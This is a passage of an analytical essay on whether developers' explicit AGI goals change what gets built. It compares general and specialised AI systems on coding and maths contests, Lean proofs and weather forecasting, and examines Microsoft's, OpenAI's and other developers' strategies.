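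They also distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is what people allow it to do. An AI might know enough to work as a medical researcher, but it couldn't do the whole job if society refused to let it run experiments on people. On this view, OpenAI's definition of AGI describes the state of the world as much as a system, because no laboratory test can show that a system outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

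This is a good argument against treating a company's announcement of AGI as a turning point, and the inconclusive dispute over GPT-6 Astra supports it. Some of the details now seem less accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor were responding to OpenAI's o3, and thought such general agents could handle only tasks where mistakes had minor consequences. Agents have since become much better at long tasks, although Astra's results on whole workflows suggest that reliability is still a problem.

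The goal can also still matter if adoption is slow. If AGI's benefits arrived 30 years late, a discount rate of 3% a year would reduce their present value by about 59%. In the invented example, a value of 1,000 would fall to about 412, and the AGI programme would still be worth about 32 more than the narrow one. Harms might not be delayed at all, because a single system could cause a disaster even if most companies hadn't adopted it. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that people can refuse to give any system that much power. But Branwen's point about speed applies here, because companies that remove human checks can finish their work sooner.

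They make one important exception, for AI systems that could improve AI research without limit. Progress might then become very fast, and some effects could be sudden. They think this is unlikely but want early warning systems for it. Definitions of AGI wouldn't help much, because a system could meet one without being able to improve itself this way, or the reverse.

### Why the endpoint still matters

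If the convergence argument is right, the stated goal is unimportant, but it matters a great deal what the programmes end up building. Suppose again that both programmes have a 10% chance of reaching AGI.

| | AGI programme | Narrow programme |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value if AGI is worth 1,000 | 140 | 141 |
| Expected value if AGI is worth −1,000 | −60 | −59 |

The choice of programme changes the result by 1, while getting good rather than bad AGI changes it by 200. A developer who never mentions AGI would then have as much reason to worry about it as one whose stated mission is to build it. Regulators would also do better to measure what systems can do, both alone and in groups, than to ask what their developers are aiming at.

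Even then, the goal might matter if it affected how well AGI turned out. Tomašev and colleagues point out that developers who deliberately assemble an AGI from parts can build in safeguards, while people might not notice an AGI that emerged by accident. If such preparation raised the value of AGI from 1,000 to 1,100 in the AGI programme alone, that programme would be worth 150, compared with 141 for the narrow one. If an explicit goal instead made developers hurry, and this lowered the value of AGI to 900, the AGI programme would be worth 130.

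## Do general systems beat specialised ones at specific tasks?

The spillover argument assumes that a narrow programme would produce technologies about as useful as those from an AGI programme. That assumption would be wrong if general systems had become the best at individual tasks, because a developer who avoided them would have worse tools even for the few jobs it cared about. Programming and mathematics contests are a good test because they have clear scores and AI developers have entered both kinds of system in them.

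### Programming contests

Contestants at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) write programs to solve six problems worth 100 points each. They can submit up to 50 programs per problem and earn partial credit for programs that handle only some cases. OpenAI entered in 2024 with o1-ioi, a version of its reasoning model o1 with extra training on coding. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares o1-ioi with o3, a later and more general model.

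OpenAI's engineers designed o1-ioi's contest strategy by hand. They split each problem into its subtasks, and the model wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each subtask. It also wrote test inputs, which the engineers' software used to group programs that gave the same outputs. The software then ranked the groups with a scoring formula the engineers had tuned on earlier contests, and used the ranking to select what to submit. With o3, the engineers did almost none of this. The model wrote about 1,000 programs for each whole problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had used the most computation.

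| System | Description | Rating on Codeforces, a contest website | IOI 2024 score, with 50 submissions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | General reasoning model | 1673 | Not given |
| o1-ioi | o1 with extra coding training and a hand-built strategy | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | Later general model | 2724 | 395.64 |

The gold medal threshold was about 360, so o3 passed it easily and o1-ioi fell well short. o3 learned part of the hand-built strategy on its own. When an answer was hard to check, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared the two programs' outputs.

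But o3 differed from o1-ioi in more than generality. OpenAI trained o3 with far more computing power and on newer data, and tested it on the IOI problems after the contest, whereas o1-ioi competed live. Comparing o1 with o1-ioi gives better evidence about specialisation, because both started from the same model. o1-ioi was rated 541 points higher, with 134 points coming from the extra coding training and 407 from the contest strategy. Specialising helped a lot, but a stronger general model surpassed o1-ioi's result within months.

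Something similar may have happened in 2026, although the evidence is messier. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, describe how Nvidia tuned its general model Nemotron 3 Ultra for programming contests. They ran the tuned system during IOI 2026, under the contestants' time limits and without internet access. It scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human scored 498.27. The run was unofficial, and the organisers didn't supervise it. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Humanize Olympiad Agents*, later gave the same problems to GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model from OpenAI, inside an ordinary coding tool, and it scored 562. Because they did this after the contest, the 27-point difference is weak evidence that the general model was better.

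OpenAI also won both divisions of the AtCoder World Tour Finals in July 2026, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). In the algorithm division, its system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, compared with 4,300 for the best human. An OpenAI researcher said the system was a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small amount of software to make it use more computation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). OpenAI says it doesn't train its systems specifically for each contest, but outsiders can't check how much contest programming the systems' general training includes.

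### Mathematics contests

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six problems worth seven points each. In 2024, Google DeepMind entered two specialised systems. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. A year later, the company entered an advanced version of its general-purpose Gemini model in a mode called Deep Think.

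| | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (2024) | Gemini Deep Think (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 28 out of 42, one point below gold | 35 out of 42, gold |
| Problems solved | Four | Five |
| Time | Minutes for one problem, up to three days for the others | Within the 4.5-hour limit for each session |
| Human translation | Experts put the problems into formal language | None |

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaGeometry 2, which could only do geometry, solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving the translation. But neither it nor AlphaProof could solve the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Deep Think did better and didn't need the translation, so a mathematician can use it without learning Lean.

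Deep Think wasn't purely general, however. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, explain that Google DeepMind gave this version extra training on mathematical reasoning and proofs, along with access to a collection of good solutions and some general tips on IMO problems. The two systems also faced different problems a year apart, and the underlying models had improved in that time. The comparison shows that a general model with some mathematical preparation could overtake a formal specialist, but we can't tell how much generality contributed.

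By 2026, the IMO had become too easy to separate the best systems. The Chinese technology companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu each reported a perfect score, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved. Deedy Das, an investor, tried the problems on AI systems and said that four scored a perfect 42, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). Three came from makers of general-purpose models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI), and the fourth from Axiom Math, a start-up that specialises in mathematics.

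These unofficial scores depend heavily on the test. Moonshot's Kimi K3 got 42 from Das but 35 in a test by Cline, the company behind a coding agent of the same name. The software around a model also affects its score. In tests described in the *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), the unmodified general model GLM 5.2 averaged 20.7 points in its maker's own coding agent and 32.0 in a different agent, AutoFyn. Only the AutoFyn score was above the gold threshold of 29.

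Extra training in mathematics didn't guarantee a top result. Nvidia's entry combined its general Nemotron model with two versions tuned to write and check proofs. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that it officially scored 30, with full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two.

### Formal proofs

Lean-Eval is a harder test, in which systems must prove research-level theorems in Lean. The specialised systems had a large lead over a general model working alone. Zhang and colleagues then put the general model into their own workflow, HOA, and it came first. The leaderboard results they report include the following.

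| System | Theorems proved, out of 304 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 in the HOA workflow | 251 |
| AxiomProver (Axiom Math) | 246 |
| Aristotle (from the start-up Harmonic) | 162 |
| Seed-Prover (from ByteDance) | 156 |
| GPT-5.6, OpenAI's official result | 112 |

So whether the general model wins depends on what counts as the general model. GPT-5.6 alone proved fewer than half as many theorems as AxiomProver. In HOA, one copy of the model writes a proof and another looks for mistakes, such as proving an easier statement than the one required. They can look up theorems the system has already proved, and a program then checks the final proof in Lean. HOA's lead of five theorems is small, and these systems didn't all use the same amount of computation.

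The effect of tools was even larger on a set of 50 university-level problems. GPT-5.6 Sol proved three of them when Zhang and colleagues only asked it for answers, 46 when it could run code and check its work, and all 50 with a workflow that added an independent reviewer. Zhang and colleagues describe these results as provisional, but testing the model only without tools would have greatly underestimated how well general models can do formal proof.

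### Weather forecasting

Specialised systems have done extremely well at predicting the weather. GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model from 2023, learned from about four decades of weather data to forecast conditions around the world up to ten days ahead. In its developers' tests, it was more accurate than the main physics-based forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on about 90% of 1,380 measures, which covered different variables, altitudes and forecast lengths. The centre has run its own AI model alongside its physics-based one since February 2025.

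The physics-based forecast is also a specialised system, so this comparison doesn't show how well a general-purpose model would do. But there is little reason to expect a language model to beat GraphCast. It learns mainly from text, while GraphCast predicts temperature, wind and other quantities at more than a million points on the globe. A general model would be more useful for running a weather model and explaining the forecast to a farmer or an airline.

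GraphCast also shows that a general method can produce a specialised system. It uses a neural network design that researchers also apply to molecules and traffic, and it learned weather patterns from data instead of relying on equations that people wrote. But like AlphaFold, the finished model does only one task.

### Small specialists and large general models

Even if a large general model gives the best answers, a smaller specialist may give good enough ones for much less money. Ficek and colleagues also tuned Nemotron 3 Nano, a small model that uses about 3 billion of its parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) for each token, compared with 55 billion for the general Nemotron 3 Ultra. The table gives scores on two 2025 contests and a larger collection of contest problems, with a single attempt at each problem.

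| Model | IOI 2025 | International Collegiate Programming Contest 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano before tuning | 21.7% | 16.9% | 17.6% |
| Nano after tuning | 48.5% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| Ultra before tuning | 45.5% | 54.0% | 72.6% |

Tuning brought the small model to roughly the level of one that uses 18 times as many parameters per token. Computation per token is roughly proportional to that number, so the small model should need much less computation per answer if its answers are about as long. But it didn't match the best general models. GLM-5.2 scored 66.0% on the IOI problems, well above both the small model and the larger one it had caught up with.

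A company also has to pay for the tuning, so the saving depends on how often it uses the model. If tuning costs $500,000, and each task costs 10 cents with a large general model and 1 cent with the small one, the company breaks even after about 5.6 million tasks. A bank that sorts millions of messages a month would reach that number quickly, but a small law firm might never reach it.

Mistakes can easily cost more than computation. If the small model fails on an extra 2% of tasks and each failure costs the company $5, the failures add an average of 10 cents per task. This is more than the 9-cent saving, so the company never breaks even, however much it uses the model. A small difference in benchmark accuracy can therefore determine which model is cheaper.

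General models are also getting cheap. In Cline's test on the IMO 2026 problems, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42 for $3.23, while the smaller general model DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 for 12 cents. Nvidia's tuned system also scored 30, but it used about 4,800 hours of processor time, which would cost $24,000 at an assumed $5 an hour. The comparison isn't fair, because official IMO graders marked Nvidia's proofs, while Cline ran its own test and listed each model's best score. Moshkov and colleagues also found that all the proofs they submitted were ready after about 1,464 hours, less than a third of the total. Still, the gap is too large to assume that a specialised system will be cheaper.

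### Mixed designs

Most of the contest systems described above combine general and specialised parts. Developers usually do this by tuning a general model for one field or connecting it to a specialised tool.

Ficek and colleagues tuned Nano, a small Nvidia model, for programming contests. They collected 22,000 contest problems and had a larger general model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, write 1.2 million worked solutions. Training Nano to imitate these solutions raised its IOI score from 21.7% to 46.7%. They then used reinforcement learning, in which Nano tried problems itself and received a reward only if its program passed every test. This added less than two percentage points. With reinforcement learning alone, the score reached just 24.9%.

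So the specialist learned most of its skill from a general model. On LiveCodeBench Pro it scored 71.6%, slightly above its teacher's 69.5%.

Connecting a general model to a specialised tool works differently, because each does a separate part of the task. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes how, in January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro wrote proofs for several of the mathematician Paul Erdős's open questions, and Aristotle, a specialised system, translated them into Lean so that a computer could check them. Checking a proof doesn't show that it is new, and one of the problems turned out to have appeared in a Chinese team selection test in 2012.

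Specialised systems can use general models too. Google DeepMind tuned a Gemini model to translate about a million ordinary mathematics problems into Lean, which gave AlphaProof far more formal problems to practise on than people had written.

Mixed designs make the choice between general and narrow goals less stark. A developer who only wants to help mathematicians can start with a general model, tune it and add a proof checker, and lose little by having a narrow goal. But one who avoids general models would probably fall behind in mathematics and programming, though perhaps not in weather forecasting.

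### What the comparisons can show

Goldfeder and colleagues support their case for specialisation with a comparison to evolution, where a species that can live in many environments is rarely the best adapted to any of them. The results for o1-ioi and the tuned Nemotron models support this for systems that start from the same model. But the best general models often have far more resources than specialised ones, so they can perform better even when many of those resources go to unrelated tasks.

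Computation during the test can distort a comparison as much as computation during training. If each attempt at a problem has an independent probability p of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose one model succeeds 10% of the time and gets ten attempts at a problem, while another succeeds 1% of the time and gets 200. If the attempts are independent, their chances of solving it are about 65% and 87%, so a reader who saw only the final scores would think the weaker model was more capable. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes, but more attempts still help.

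Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, show that extra computation can greatly improve a model's results without any new training. They used gpt-oss-120b, a general model that OpenAI lets anyone download, to write many programs for each problem, and software to choose among them. This method reached the IOI 2025 gold medal threshold of 438.3 points, while a single attempt by the same model earned about 244 in their tests.

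The effects of specialised training and of computation during the test are easier to separate for Nvidia's small model. Specialised training raised its score on the IOI 2025 problems by 161 points, from 130 to 291. Repeated attempts, with feedback on which subtasks it had solved, added another 177 points, bringing it to 468. If a rival general model had used the same number of attempts, some of the specialised model's apparent advantage would have disappeared.

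Extra attempts help only if the good ones can be identified. During the 2024 contest, o1-ioi scored 213 with 50 submissions per problem. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362.14, just above the gold threshold. The model had already written programs good enough for gold, but there was no reliable way to select them for submission under the 50-submission limit.

A test of generality alone would have to train two versions of the same model with equal amounts of computation, one on a single field and the other on many, then give both the same tools and number of attempts. None of these comparisons does this, so they are more useful for choosing a system to buy than for explaining why it works.

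### When each approach does better

Which kind of system does better depends heavily on the type of data. General-purpose models do best at tasks involving language or code, because their training data contains so much of both. Specialised models have an advantage with data that is plentiful in one field but rare in ordinary text, such as decades of atmospheric measurements. This advantage could shrink if developers trained general models directly on scientific measurements, but those models would then have to handle a very different kind of data as well as everything else.

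Specialised training also works best when a computer can check the answer. Tests can check a program and Lean can check a proof, so a system can practise millions of times without a person marking its work. Proofs in ordinary language are harder to check. Nvidia's mathematics system used other copies of the model to judge its proofs, and near the end of the contest their scores implied a total of about 32, but the official score was 30. A separate group of AI judges made almost the same mistake, giving too much credit on the two problems the system had failed to solve. Training on judgments like these could teach a model to write proofs that are convincing but wrong. General models have the same problem, but their users are at least not relying on extra specialised skill that nobody can verify.

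A small specialist suits a stable, high-volume task, because a company can spread the cost of tuning over many uses. If the task changes or a much better general model appears, the company may have to pay for tuning again before it has recovered the first cost. o1-ioi's advantage lasted only months, so a company that needed a year to recover its investment would have done better to wait for o3.

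## Does an explicit AGI goal change what gets built?

The ideal test of a goal's effect would compare one company's work before and after it adopted the goal, while its money, staff and rivals stayed the same. Microsoft is the closest real case. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* that the company's agreement with OpenAI barred it from pursuing AGI on its own until October 2025, and also capped the size of the models it could train.

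### What Microsoft built under the bar

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Legg, joined Microsoft in March 2024 to run its consumer AI products. He told Goldman and Kahn that the cap was "a big limitation" for such a large company. Microsoft still developed smaller language models and systems for images and voice, according to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*.

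In August 2025 Microsoft announced two of these. MAI-Voice-1 turns text into speech and can produce a minute of audio in under a second on a single chip. MAI-1-preview is a general text model that Microsoft hoped to use in its Copilot assistant. Microsoft trained it on about 15,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while xAI had used more than 100,000 to train its model Grok (Albergotti, 2025, *Microsoft unveils powerful new homegrown AI models*). So the ban on pursuing AGI didn't stop Microsoft from building a general-purpose model. The model was fairly small, possibly because of the cap or because Microsoft wanted something cheap.

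During this period, Microsoft built MAI-DxO, a specialised system for diagnosing difficult medical cases. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) reports that it solves 85% of a set of published cases, while doctors reach about 20% at best, though the doctors couldn't look anything up or consult colleagues. MAI-DxO is software that prompts an existing language model to act as a panel of doctors, rather than a medical model itself, and it did best with OpenAI's o3 (*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, 2025). Microsoft could specialise in medicine because OpenAI, which was aiming at AGI, had already built the general model.

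### What changed afterwards

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners. A computing cap still applied only if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI, and that cap was far above the size of the leading models of the time.

Nine days later, Suleyman announced a superintelligence team, but said it would build systems that "tend towards the domain specific", with limits on their autonomy. In Reuters' *Microsoft launches ‘superintelligence’ team targeting medical diagnosis to start*, he said Microsoft wasn't chasing an "infinitely capable generalist" because he doubted anyone could control autonomous machines that improve themselves. He preferred specialist models that might improve batteries or design molecules, and expected "medical superintelligence" within two to three years.

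His plans were broader than this suggests. One of the three applications in his essay is a very general product, an AI companion that helps people learn, get things done and cope with daily life. He also told Axios that future gains would come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, and that Microsoft was pursuing this too.

In March 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, put another executive in charge of the Copilot products so that Mustafa Suleyman could concentrate on superintelligence. Both men explained the change to employees in memos, published as Nadella and Suleyman, *Announcing Copilot leadership update*. They wrote about research breakthroughs, but also about cutting the cost of running AI services and tuning models for business customers.

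| Date | Microsoft's position | Main releases |
|---|---|---|
| June to August 2025 | Barred from pursuing AGI | Diagnosis system, voice model, small general text model |
| April 2026 | Superintelligence team in place | Transcription, voice and image models |
| June 2026 | Same | First reasoning model, plus coding, image and speech models |
| November 2026 | Same | Coding, cybersecurity, image, transcription and live conversation models |

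Microsoft's superintelligence team released its first models in April. VentureBeat's *Microsoft launches 3 new AI models in direct shot at OpenAI* lists them as a transcription system, an image generator and MAI-Voice-1, which Microsoft had already announced while the bar was in force. None was obviously a step towards superintelligence. Suleyman said that ten people built the audio model and fewer than ten built the image model.

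The June releases included MAI-Thinking-1, a general model that reasons through a problem before answering. It has a trillion parameters, of which it uses 35 billion at a time. The Decoder's *Build 2026* (2026) judged it roughly level with V3.2, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Microsoft also introduced Scout, an agent that runs in the background all day, scheduling meetings and preparing briefings. Its autonomy is modest, but greater than that of a tool that only responds to questions.

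Microsoft's medical work became more specialised too. Suleyman's *Building a hill-climbing machine* (2026) describes an agreement between Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, to build a healthcare model from Microsoft's general technology and the clinic's anonymised patient data. Before the model existed, Suleyman claimed that it would reach a level general-purpose systems "simply cannot match". Microsoft's medical transcription tool, Dragon Copilot Transcribe, was already handling 10 million patient visits a month by November, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Microsoft кидає виклик GPT і Claude*.

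The November announcement was mostly about price. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) claims that MAI Code 2 reaches 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price. The Indian Express' *Microsoft takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with cheaper AI models, flexible licensing* cautions that Microsoft chose the benchmarks and that promotional discounts may explain part of the price difference. It also notes that a model tuned for everyday coding will be worse at advanced mathematics.

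Version numbers roughly indicate where the team's effort went. Between April and November, Microsoft's transcription model went from version 1 to version 2 and its image model from 2 to 2.7. By November it had also released a second version of its coding model, while its general reasoning model was still MAI-Thinking-1. This pattern may not last, because Microsoft says it is working on a larger general-purpose model, which would take longer to build than a transcription system.

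### Why the Microsoft case is hard to interpret

After Microsoft gained permission to aim at AGI, it mostly went on building speech, image and coding models. This is only weak evidence that the goal makes little difference, because Microsoft's aim may not have changed very much. Suleyman had replaced a ban on AGI with a preference for specialised systems, so the company was allowed to pursue AGI without necessarily wanting to.

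The bar limited the scale of Microsoft's models as well as its aim. OpenAI eased both restrictions on the same day, so MAI-Thinking-1 could be the result of Microsoft's new ambition or just of being allowed to train bigger models.

Microsoft's access to OpenAI's models is an even bigger complication. Microsoft could already put them in its products before October 2025, and it has a licence to them until 2032, so it had no urgent need for its own general model and could concentrate on products where a cheaper specialist model would do. A company given the same freedom but without such a partner might have built a general model first.

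Ordinary business reasons could explain most of the rest. Nadella had described AI models as a commodity, and The Decoder's *Microsoft restructures AI division to chase superintelligence* suggests that he changed course partly because outside suppliers were gaining control of what happens inside Microsoft's software. *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) reports that Ali Farhadi, who now leads the superintelligence team, describes its long-term mission as self-sufficiency. Cost also mattered. Semafor's *Microsoft’s AI chief on the greatest game of catchup ever played* reports that Microsoft told some employees they would lose access to Anthropic's coding tool, partly because it was expensive. A company with no interest in superintelligence would have had the same reasons to build cheap models of its own.

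In eWeek's *Microsoft AI CEO* (2026), Suleyman calls the specialised models building blocks for superintelligence rather than a separate business. That may be true of the reasoning and coding models, but a transcription system's contribution is less clear, except perhaps for training data and revenue.

### Projects that AGI laboratories keep and drop

OpenAI has had an explicit AGI goal throughout, so its choices may show more about the goal's effects. In July 2019, when Microsoft first invested, OpenAI said that building a product was the obvious way to cover its costs but "would mean changing our focus". It planned to license some of its technology to Microsoft instead. Willison (2026) quotes the statement in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, which traces the part of the agreement that tied Microsoft's rights to AGI.

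This policy didn't last long. OpenAI began selling access to its language models in 2020, launched ChatGPT in 2022, and now makes software for programmers and office workers. Its explicit goal of AGI evidently didn't stop it from becoming a product company once research had become expensive enough.

The goal seems to have had more influence on which research projects OpenAI kept. OpenAI Five beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, and OpenAI then retired the system. A games company might have turned it into a product, but OpenAI wanted to learn how to train such systems. It had used the same training software to teach a robot hand to handle objects, and the hand later learned to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. OpenAI still closed its robotics team. Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who had led the team, explained in 2021 that robotics lacked data, while other fields had plenty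 and were progressing faster. A robotics company would probably have collected more data instead. OpenAI started hiring for robotics again in 2024, when general models had become good enough to make robots look more promising.

So OpenAI treated robotics as one possible route to AGI and dropped it when another looked better. Money might explain the decision instead, since robots are expensive and language models were about to become very profitable. But Zaremba made the decision more than a year before ChatGPT, when those profits were still speculative.

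Like Google DeepMind with AlphaFold, OpenAI has taken on narrow projects. In 2025, it and Retro Biosciences, a company that studies ageing, trained a small model, GPT-4b micro, to redesign proteins that turn adult cells back into stem cells. OpenAI reported that the new proteins raised markers of this process more than 50-fold in the laboratory. A biotechnology firm with no interest in AGI could have chosen the same project.

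The start-up Safe Superintelligence takes the goal more literally. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it in June 2024 with "one goal and one product", a safe superintelligence, and planned to sell nothing before building it. OpenAI described the same policy in 2019 but gave it up. A company whose goal was to sell useful software could not have adopted it.

### Automating AI research

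A developer that wants AGI as soon as possible has an obvious reason to automate its own research, and OpenAI made this an explicit target. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". The intern can complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but people still direct it and set the research priorities. OpenAI wants a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

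Any software company would like to automate expensive work, so it may seem that the AGI goal adds nothing here. But the goal affects how far automation is worth taking. Suppose AI does a share f of research instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed. The whole process then becomes

1 / (1 − f)

times as fast.

| Share of research automated | Saving in researchers' time | Speed of research |
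|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 99% | 100 times |

A company that mainly wants to save money gets most of the benefit by automating 90% of the work. Going from 90% to 99% saves only another 9% of the original cost, which might not be worth the trouble or risk. But the same step makes research ten times faster again, so a company racing to AGI has much more reason to remove the last few people from the process.

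Real research wouldn't speed up this much, because experiments take time and need chips however quickly an AI thinks of them. If experiments that can't be sped up take a fifth of the total time, research can never become more than five times as fast. The difference in incentives would also be smaller, though it wouldn't disappear.

The distinction between developers that aim at AGI and those that don't is less clear at Microsoft. Suleyman rejects the race to AGI but pursues self-improving AI anyway, because he expects it to perform best. So competition alone might push companies toward self-improving AI, at least those that want the best models.

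### Developers that disclaim the goal

Arthur Mensch, who runs the French company Mistral, told the New York Times in 2024 that talk of AGI was about "creating God", and that as an atheist he didn't believe in it. The founders of the Canadian company Cohere say they want to make businesses more productive and aren't trying to build AGI.

Cohere and Mistral both sell general-purpose models without having an AGI goal, which suggests that the goal is not what leads developers to build them. Cohere offers Command A, a language model for business use, along with specialised models for translation and for searching documents. Mistral offers a chatbot and a family of general models, plus others for coding, speech and reading scanned documents. DeepSeek is a good comparison because its technical report on the model DeepSeek-V3 (2024) calls AGI the company's "ultimate goal".

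| Developer | Attitude to AGI | General model | Total parameters | Parameters used for each token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | Not a goal | Command A (2025) | 111 billion | 111 billion |
| Mistral | Chief executive rejects the idea | Mistral Large 3 (2025) | 675 billion | 41 billion |
| DeepSeek | Ultimate goal | DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion |
| Microsoft | Wants superintelligence but rejects a race to AGI | MAI-Thinking-1 (2026) | 1 trillion | 35 billion |

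Mistral and DeepSeek hold opposite views on AGI but built models with almost the same number of parameters. Training data and computation also affect how capable a model is, but nobody could tell from the parameter counts which company was aiming at AGI.

Cohere's model is much smaller in total, but its customers' needs can explain this. Banks and governments often want to keep their data on their own computers, and Cohere advertises that Command A runs on just two chips. A developer that wanted AGI and had the same customers might well sell them the same model and keep a larger one for research.

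Autonomy doesn't separate the two groups either. Mistral has released models for coding agents that can edit a whole software project, and Cohere sells North, a system whose agents do office tasks using a company's own files and software. Branwen's point that waiting for human approval is expensive applies whatever the developer's goal.

The clearer difference is at the largest scale. OpenAI used more than 100,000 processors to train GPT-6 Astra. Neither Mistral nor Cohere has trained on nearly that many, and neither seems to have set a date for an automated AI researcher. But both have far less money than OpenAI, so they may disclaim AGI as a goal partly because they couldn't afford to pursue it.

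### National strategies

China's central government has set its AI targets mainly for how widely AI is used. In August 2025, its State Council published opinions on an "AI Plus" initiative to spread AI through six areas, including science, industry and public services. The council aims for adoption of smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Local officials can check targets like these without deciding whether any system is generally intelligent.

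The State Council also called for better underlying models, so this isn't a choice of narrow AI over general-purpose AI. Translation makes the comparison harder, because the usual Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI. A Chinese policy that uses the term might be meant to reach human-level ability or just to fund language models.

DeepSeek set its AGI goal in this environment. It grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which paid for its early work, so at first it didn't need government grants or many customers. Its case suggests that even in a country with a powerful state, national strategy doesn't determine the goals of companies that have their own money. DeepSeek also releases its models for anyone to download, which helps the government meet its adoption targets, so the state can get the applications it wants from a company with a different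 goal.

India's government has been more explicit about preferring small models. The finance ministry's *Economic Survey 2025–26* argues that India would gain more from application-specific models and shared infrastructure than from competing on scale. Its reasons are mostly practical, such as the cost of computing power and limited capital. A small model that works in several Indian languages on a cheap phone could reach people a larger one wouldn't.

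But India is also funding general models. The IndiaAI Mission, approved in March 2024, has a five-year budget of about 10,372 crore rupees (around $1.25 billion), part of which pays for Indian language models. In 2025 the mission chose the start-up Sarvam AI to build one. The government wanted a general model that it didn't have to get from abroad, which is much the same reason Microsoft gives for building its own.

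Both governments mostly want AI's economic benefits, and ended up supporting general-purpose models. India's lower spending is probably due more to its budget than to any view about AGI. A rich country that rejected AGI and still spent heavily on AI would be a better test.

### When searching for a goal makes it harder to reach

An explicit goal could also be counterproductive. The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley report a case in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011). They used simulated evolution to produce small neural networks that steered a robot through a maze. In each run, the robots that did best by some standard became the parents of later ones, and Lehman and Stanley compared different standards.

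The obvious standard was how close a robot finished to the exit. The alternative, novelty search, ignored the exit and rewarded robots for finishing somewhere unusual. A robot's novelty was its average distance from the k most similar robots,

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

where x is the place where the robot finished and μ₁ to μₖ are the nearest places where other robots, past or present, had finished. If the three nearest finishing points are 1, 2 and 3 units away, the novelty is 2. If they are 20, 30 and 40 units away, it is 30.

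The harder maze had dead ends close to the exit. A robot that got stuck in one scored well on distance, while a robot on the correct route had to move away from the exit first and scored badly. Evolution therefore kept producing robots that went into the dead ends. Under novelty search, robots stopped earning rewards for finishing in a dead end once many others had finished there, so later robots ended up in other parts of the maze.

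| Standard for choosing parents | Easier maze, successful runs | Harder maze, successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the exit | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Random choice | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

Even in the easier maze, novelty search needed about a third as many attempts on average as a search that aimed at the exit. In the harder maze, aiming at the exit worked no better than choosing parents at random.

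Stanley and Lehman later applied this idea to science and society in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015). They argue that the steps towards an ambitious discovery rarely resemble the discovery, so people who judge each step by its closeness to the goal will reject the ones they need. The history of AI partly supports this, since the transformer came from work on translation.

The maze was a favourable case for novelty search, though, because it was small and enclosed, so a search for new places to finish would eventually cover most of it. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, robots could be novel by wandering off into empty space. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 for a search that rewarded closeness to the exit, a difference that was not statistically significant. Research is more like the open maze, because there are endless new projects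 and most lead nowhere useful.

Attempts also take far fewer resources in a simulation. Lehman and Stanley allowed up to 250,000 of them per run, but no laboratory can train 250,000 large models to see which are interesting. Researchers have to choose which models to train using some idea of what is promising, and a distant goal can help provide one.

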